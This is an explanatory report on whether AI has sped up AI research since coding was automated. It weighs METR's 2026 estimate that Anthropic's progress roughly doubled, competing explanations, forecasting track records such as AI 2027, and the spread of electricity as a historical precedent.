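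Some observations would still favor one version over another. Under Amdahl's law, coding should fall to a small part of researchers' time while the pace of algorithmic progress rises a little and then levels off. CSET suggests tracking that pace through the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text). In an explosion, the pace would keep rising with the same number of people and chips. Under the expanding pie, researchers would keep moving to new tasks that AI can't do. The monitoring work that Anthropic's employees have taken on could be an early example, unless agents soon take it over too.

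CSET also suggests watching whom companies hire and how they divide their compute. A company that hires fewer junior engineers and more scientists probably expects to automate coding but not judgment. Wilmers and colleagues report a similar shift at Anthropic, where junior roles make up a smaller share of technical hiring and managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment. But hiring would lag badly in an explosion, because a company could sideline its researchers before it stopped recruiting them. The share of compute that goes to experiments designed mainly by AI might be a faster signal, since it would show how far managers trust AI's judgment.

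Benchmarks could give earlier warning if they covered the right tasks. CSET arranges research tasks in a ladder, from engineering through conducting experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy. It knew of several benchmarks for engineering and a few for experiments, but none for proposing ideas or setting strategy. How long AI takes to climb the lower rungs may help predict when it will reach the upper ones.

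Companies could also test the compute limit directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labor and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the extra labor to save money. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, automated coding can't speed up research much, however good the agents become.

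## Has AI research sped up since coding was automated?

Without such experiments, outsiders depend on what AI companies let them see. The closest look so far was METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. The public evidence is consistent with anything from almost no speedup to nearly a tripling of the pace, and most of the evidence that AI caused the speedup is secret. OpenAI has also published data showing a sharp acceleration in 2026, but a backlog of ordinary human research could explain much of it.

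### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff were at the company between August 12 and October 29 and together put in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time workers. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

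The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes models that Anthropic never released, which METR dated by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval leaves out the largest uncertainties. It covers error in each model's score but not the choice of models to include, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Any such index must also assume how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, which affects how large a step each gain represents. Under other assumptions about difficulty, the ratio ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

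The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent climb look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Most of METR's team still settled on a factor of about two, partly because of evidence they couldn't publish. They weren't unanimous, and they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Their estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

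Much depends on the unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. The estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models and 1.9 with them. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well. If that is what happened, part of the doubling was a one-time gain from a new, larger family of models, but progress still accelerated. METR thinks the newer models make a lasting change more likely than a jump alone.

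### Was AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, but calls the figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

The researchers METR interviewed gave different explanations for the speedup. One said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they were trying far more ideas. The forty data mixes are a similar example. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute anything highly significant to the core parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life" that this could come soon. So if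 AI caused the speedup, it has done so mainly by helping people.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR lists the kinds of material it saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing evidence may not be decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

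The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed.

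The threshold and METR's estimate use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If so, twice the rate of progress in that period would be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The argument has three steps, the first of which is about what progress consists of.

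Cotra models a model's capability as its training compute multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use that compute, so the growth rates of the two add. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its old pace, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms used to supply a share *a* of progress, they now have to improve 1 + 1/*a* times as fast. That is 3 times as fast if *a* is one half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, which also allows for uncertainty about how large the speedup was and how much of it AI caused.

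Algorithmic progress may account for more than two thirds of the growth in model capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that it has dominated that growth in recent years (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If it supplied 90%, algorithms would need to improve only 2.1 times as fast. But nobody knows the share well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of algorithmic progress nearly tenfold. Much of what people call algorithmic progress may also be better training data, which a company can partly buy.

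Cotra then estimates how much extra research labor would make algorithms improve that much faster. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, labor must become 4 to 9 times as effective for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives labor a slightly larger weight, 0.55, which would lower the range to 3.5 to 7.4 times.

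The assumption about experiment compute is much more doubtful. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, since they had more ideas to test. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. One researcher METR interviewed described being limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

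If both inputs grow by the same factor, progress speeds up by that factor, and labor needs to become only 2 to 3 times as effective. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, gives Tadepalli's breakdown of the speedup as 44% from AI, 36% from experiment compute and 20% unexplained. The breakdown assumes that each extra chip costs Anthropic as much as the last. The cost probably rises, because the company has to take chips from training or customers. But by Tadepalli's numbers, it would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute for AI's share to reach 80%.

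The extra compute should probably count as an effect of AI when the question is whether automated coding speeds up research, because Anthropic would have had less reason to shift chips to experiments without AI. Estimates of how productive researchers have become should leave it out.

The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The first row assumes that the doubling is accurate and that AI caused all of it. The other rows use METR's estimates of 1.9 and 1.4 and assume that AI caused 80% of the extra speed.

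| Overall speedup | Labor uplift if algorithms were half of past progress | Labor uplift if they were two thirds | Two thirds, with experiment compute growing in step with labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, all due to AI | 9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 1.9, 80% due to AI | 6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 1.4, 80% due to AI | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The final step takes Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one takes more work to find. Hiring used to make up for this, but staff numbers can't suddenly grow much faster, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace.

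The size of this correction depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long AI has been driving the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues make the rough assumption that tripling research inputs triples efficiency. On that assumption, if algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast and experiment compute stays on its old path, labor has to be about 6 times as effective at first, 14 times after three months, and nearly 170 times after a year. Anthropic's researchers are surely not 170 times as productive, so if the acceleration has lasted a year, at least one assumption must be wrong. The AI-driven part may be recent, as METR's view of late 2025 suggests, experiment compute may have grown faster than before, or ideas may be getting harder to find more slowly than assumed.

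### Does a tenfold uplift fit other evidence?

A tenfold uplift is a strong claim. Redwood Research describes a fourfold uplift as being as useful to the company as if its technical staff did everything four times as fast without AI. In Cotra's version of a tenfold uplift, researchers would think, read and talk ten times faster. That would help much more than employing ten times as many researchers, because large teams spend time coordinating.

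Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report something similar. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the result as very loose evidence. The polls also asked about speed rather than value. Someone who now makes ten charts in the time one used to take probably didn't need all ten, so the value of their work rises less than their speed. In METR (2026), a survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but getting only 1.4 to 2 times as much value from the work.

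The code figures imply an uplift of about 2.5 in the second quarter, by Kwa's estimate, and between 3.7 and 12 in the third, if the strange 45-fold figure is right. An uplift between 3 and 6 in October 2026 seems easier to reconcile with all of this than one of 10.

The research feedback loop could still be strong. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits it into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson, who works at Forethought, now thinks the first link is much stronger than expected, because two years' worth of gains on the index seems to have added a great deal of AI labor. The other two links look only slightly stronger. A doubling without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the view that extra labor barely helps, but it doesn't test whether compute will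 cap the speedup at several times the present pace. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's speedup

Hiring is the simplest alternative explanation. Anthropic grew quickly, but it was already growing before October 2025, so the earlier rate reflects a good deal of hiring. By Cotra's arithmetic, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast through hiring alone would take about six times as many researchers as the old trend would have supplied, and probably more, because larger teams are harder to coordinate. Hiring may have contributed, but it is unlikely to account for most of a doubling.

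Tuning to benchmarks could raise scores without making models much more useful. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR says that it is uncertain how its benchmark figures relate to wider real-world ability, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models are getting near the top scores.

The best-developed rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong that continued into 2026, compares the companies on Epoch AI's public index. The best score across the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but the change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled, and Anthropic then took the lead. On this account, each company's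 rate doubled once, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning took hold, and this happened later at Anthropic. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because agents were still too weak.

This fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which included other developers, and its concern that the baseline was slow. It doesn't explain why METR attributed most of the current speedup to AI after seeing the internal data. METR's time horizons don't settle the question either. They now double every 3.6 months, but the slower rate used for comparison is an average over 2019 to 2025, so it can't show whether the doubling sped up in 2024 or after coding agents improved.

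If Anthropic was catching up, its progress in 2027 should stay roughly linear at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up research, progress should instead keep getting faster as the models improve.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining loss is a different kind of evidence, measuring how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them. The loss, expressed as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run,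 would have suggested a slowdown.

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line was almost flat. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The 2026 break therefore shows that one part of OpenAI's research started to progress again after stalling.

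There is also a human explanation for it. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up, and used its accumulated compute for a series of larger models. The dates fit well, and gw calls this the null hypothesis. It is also compatible with OpenAI's own expectations, since Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of new pretraining methods as early as 2027.

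The measurements may be flawed. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. The sample is also all code, so the numbers could exaggerate general progress if OpenAI put more code into its training data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of December 5 on why the loss data break from their trend when two capability indexes do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

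Kaplan responded to Pachocki in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. It includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, on capability, so the pace at Anthropic had not obviously slowed after METR left.

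In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, often far fewer. Some of them advanced the frontier. This supports METR's conclusion that bigger training runs did not cause the speedup. It is much weaker evidence of whether people or AI found the better methods, or of how much compute Anthropic spent on the experiments behind them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

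### Measuring it better

Anthropic had earlier relied partly on asking its staff. In its February 2026 risk report, it cited an internal survey about using Claude Opus 4.6 when arguing that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review that May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

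METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic's argument ignored the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to automate it fully. By November, METR thought this was probably happening.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and recommend using them together, because no single one tracks automation perfectly. Several bear directly on the disputes about Anthropic:

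- **The distribution of compute** among uses such as experiments, training and running AI agents would test Tadepalli's explanation.
- **The number of researchers** would show how much hiring could have contributed.
- **The capital share of R&D spending**, meaning the part that goes to things like chips instead of people, should rise if AI is replacing research labor.
- **Researchers' use of their time** would help show whether coding still limits them. If they code far less than before and progress keeps accelerating, some other input must be doing more of the work.
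- **What AI systems have permission to do**, and how often staff use AI in high-stakes decisions, would show whether AI is moving from coding to judgment.

Chan and colleagues consider the first three relatively easy for companies to track. Randomized comparisons of people and AI take much more effort, and even the easily tracked figures can be commercially sensitive. They therefore suggest that governments collect some of the data confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. That would address the concern Anthropic gave for its redactions, that the information could help competitors go faster.

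Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. Its September measures cover the share of research that AI performs, how the company allocates compute, and how well people oversee its agents. But midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

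## How accurate have forecasts based on coding progress been?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled surprised many forecasters, including some at METR, according to Mowshowitz. Since 2025, forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve at checkable programming tasks, and they have overestimated how soon it would take over other work. But only about ten forecasts are precise enough to score, and most come from a small group of people who read each other's work, so the pattern could be luck. Current forecasts for when AI research will be fully automated range from the end of 2027 to the early 2030s.

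### How AI 2027 got from coding to research

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes the best-known argument that automating coding will lead to automating AI research. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and is far better than people at all mental work by December.

The argument starts with a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run.

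Jurkovic and Lifland extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was 15 minutes in March 2025 and which they estimated was doubling every 4.5 months. The forecast then depends mainly on how long the horizon has to be. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was 10 years on METR's tasks, which Lifland considered equivalent to about six months on real ones.

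The forecast also depends on whether the doublings of the time horizon speed up. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If so, the doublings would take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.6 months and so on. Infinitely many of them would fit into 45 months, so by December 2028 the horizon would exceed any length the job requires.

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each takes 10% less time than the last |
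|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

These dates leave out some adjustments. Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for agents to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have unreleased models. They also assumed that AI would speed up its own development. The median result was 2027 for both, but the 80% intervals ran to 2033 for Jurkovic and 2039 for Lifland.

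Their other method started from the date when models would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and added time for everything the benchmark leaves out. Lifland allowed six months for agents to learn to work from a vague description without tests, while professional forecasters using the same method allowed 18 months. If AI learned coding first because computers can check code, this guess may be the most important number in the calculation.

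In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) forecast what would happen after AI reaches the superhuman coder stage. For each stage, they guessed how long people without AI help or more compute would need to reach the next one, and how much AI would speed up that work.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next stage |
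|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: as good as the best person, but much faster | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best person | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence: vastly better than people at all mental work | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

If the speedup rises steadily from 5 to 25 while the AI does four years' worth of work, the work takes about five months, the gap between March and August 2027.

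Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times as fast but research only five times, because teams would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. If coding is 40% of research and researchers move the time they save to other tasks, unlimited coding makes research five times as fast when σ (how easily extra coding makes up for other work) is about 0.68, a little above Tadepalli's 0.61. The fivefold speedup is therefore optimistic but not unreasonable, at least before accounting for any limit from compute.

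The later speedups have much weaker support. The figure of 25 rests mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a 2,500-fold speedup might require researchers to choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, stop wasting half of them, and use 1/25 as much compute per experiment, each of which would be a remarkable achievement.

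### How the authors changed their forecasts

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but never more likely than not. The most likely year can come well before the median, the date by which a forecaster gives even odds. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Some newspapers later compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the change in the authors' forecasts look larger than it was.

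Kokotajlo and Lifland did revise their forecasts. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) introduced a new calculation that, with median assumptions, moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031.

About two of the five extra years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it fully automates coding. The old calculation had ignored diminishing returns to research, and a bug had made the early speedups too large. Updated estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments added about a year each. METR's finding ten months later suggests that the revised early speedup may be too small.

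The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates for an "automated coder", which exists when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

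A forecasting method whose results change this much after a few new models is fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one assumption, how much easier each doubling gets, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on coding uplift. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no gain. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028. If uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, and the doubling time was three and a half months, the date would be about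 May 2027.

The estimates in *My picture of the present in AI* fit Kokotajlo's assumptions well. It puts engineering uplift at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by April. At that rate, the uplift above 1 doubles about every five months, and total uplift reaches 2 by August. This agreement isn't independent support, because Kokotajlo partly deferred to other researchers' views when choosing the doubling time.

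A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date. The authors found the agreement encouraging, but they chose the assumptions for all three methods and acknowledged that they may have subconsciously favored their existing views.

### Forecasts that can be scored

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* dates to between June and September 2025. He added that by about March 2026 AI might be "writing essentially all of the code". Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, but even at Anthropic the forecast came true about a year late.

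METR's original doubling time of seven months described past data, and many people extended it into the future. Starting from 50 minutes in March 2025, it would put the longest time horizon at about six hours by November 2026, but METR measured up to 27 hours. Lifland and Jurkovic point out that the paper that reported the seven-month figure also gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, based on few data points. That rate would have led to about 44 hours, while their own compromise of 4.5 months would have given 18.

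Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that, so the forecast was probably too low, though it falls within METR's range of uncertainty.

Forecasts about jobs are harder to score because few of them have dates. In November 2023, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when "99% of currently fully remote jobs will be automatable" was 2027. Judging by the Remote Labor Index, AI would have to improve very quickly to meet that date.

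| Made | Forecast | Outcome so far | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Kokotajlo: even odds that AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs by 2027 | 15.8% of freelance projects (mid-2026) | Probably too fast, but not yet due |
| 2024 | A researcher in Owen's interviews: a productivity gain of 20–50% is an extremely optimistic upper bound | About 150% at Anthropic by mid-2026, by Kwa's estimate | Too slow |
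| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Anthropic passed 90% in September 2026 | Too fast by at least a year |
| March 2025 | METR's seven-month doubling: about 6 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Too slow by a factor of about four |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: overall pace of progress | 70–90% of the forecast pace by August 2026, as graded by the AI Futures Project | Somewhat too fast |
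| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: AI becomes more prominent in public opinion | No rise in the survey the authors had chosen | Too fast |
| For 2025 | Forecasters' predictions of benchmark scores | Scores were lower overall, according to Epoch AI | Too fast |
| Late 2025 | Greenblatt, extending METR's trend: 16 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours by November | Too slow |
| For 2026 | Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.9 times at Anthropic, by METR's estimate | Probably too slow |

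Some other forecasts are still open or in dispute. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". FutureSearch (2026) gave a 43% chance that this meets a strict definition, mainly because it is unclear whether the system counts as autonomous. Greenblatt also expected that by early 2027 agents would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a company's own engineers a full day. In 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, so this forecast may prove too fast, even though Greenblatt's forecast for METR's tests was too slow.

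### Is there a pattern?

The three forecasts about use, jobs and public attention all predicted faster change than occurred. If each error were equally likely to go either way, all three would err in the same direction about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of a bias. Capability forecasts have erred in both directions. Forecasters underestimated time horizons and research speedups but overestimated benchmark scores in 2025, and *AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of progress.

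The errors in these forecasts aren't independent. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. Two straight lines fit those measures best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. METR's seven-month doubling time is an average over both periods. Anyone who extended the older trend would therefore have predicted too little progress for the same reason, so several such misses are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

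In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt reports having expected time horizons on large programming projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times METR's figures. By April 2026 they looked closer to twenty times. Greenblatt's explanation is that agents can write their own tests for such projects and keep improving the program until it passes, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the project. In one experiment, an agent did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on a software project, though the code quality was low.

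On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, by contrast, Greenblatt thinks horizons are two or three times shorter than METR's. The same forecaster can therefore predict progress that is too slow on checkable projects and too fast on ordinary work in the same year. This would explain why forecasts about jobs have been too fast while forecasts about tests have been too slow, and it gives a reason to expect both errors to continue. It doesn't explain why forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were too high.

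### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's own ratings of how much of its research Claude does. According to Mowshowitz, he projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. This assumes that the rise in those ratings between February and August will continue to the top of the scale. None of the work had reached the top level by August, so there is no trend yet for reaching it.

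The AI Futures Project calculates that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events keep moving at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, or in early 2028 at 60%. One of its members, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His probabilities are lower than the calculation's output because the calculation may be missing something. These forecasts are for coding, and the automation of research would come later.

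Redwood Research expects slower progress. In April 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast later summarized Greenblatt's expectation as 2030 "or something". METR's simpler calculation from February 2026, which uses 8 assumptions compared with the AI Futures Project's 33, gives 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032. Greenblatt's April forecast and METR's calculation both predate METR's visit to Anthropic, which led many people to expect automation sooner.

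Most of the disagreement is about research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them well. Greenblatt found that agents' poor judgment was the biggest obstacle to automating small safety research projects, and that their judgment was improving much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. Greenblatt thinks AI is at least several years from using expensive experiments as efficiently as the best researchers do. The AI Futures Project cites early results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tests of research taste. Those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, where AI has repeatedly done better than on other tasks, so the results may do little to resolve the disagreement.

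Other bottlenecks could also persist. Lifland thinks a shortage of good training data would probably delay automation a little. Halstead suggests that coding uplift could stall if agents become more capable without becoming more trustworthy, because people would still have to check their work.

Better benchmark forecasts wouldn't end the disagreement about when automation will arrive. Epoch AI notes that people who expect the same scores can still expect automation at very different times, because they disagree about what the scores mean. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize.

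Some of the forecasts of the fastest progress can be checked soon. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, which gave this about a 6% chance, would call the forecast clearly wrong if by July 2027 AI obviously couldn't automate AI R&D, other remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. In Todd's extrapolation, Claude leads Anthropic's research at about the same time.

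## How long did electricity and computers take to spread beyond their first users?

American factories first ran machines on electric motors in 1883, but the big gain in productivity came in the 1920s. About 25 years passed between the first microprocessor and a clear rise in US productivity growth. In both cases, the heaviest early users indicated fairly well which industries would use the technology most decades later, but were a poor guide to the timing.

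Electricity and computers are the usual precedents for AI because economists class both as general-purpose technologies. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, say that such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and lowering its users' costs, and makes other inventions easier. Most technologies do all of this to some degree, so there is no clear boundary between general-purpose technologies and others. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, worry that economists' lists of such technologies have grown too long to be believable.

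### From one shaft to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes metal shafts about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

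Edison's company opened the first commercial central power station in New York in September 1882, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms, which let the mill draw power from a dam upriver but changed nothing on the factory floor.

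In the 1890s some companies began to use group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops, and managers could shut down one shop without stopping the others. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. But fuel for power was usually only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

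The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. It usually cost more to install than group drive, because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's peak demand. But it removed the shafts, so managers could arrange machines in the order the product needed them, move one without disturbing the rest, and run cranes overhead. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so companies could build lighter, single-story factories. In 1901 the engineering professor Francis Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers that output had often risen 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

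### Why the gains waited until the 1920s

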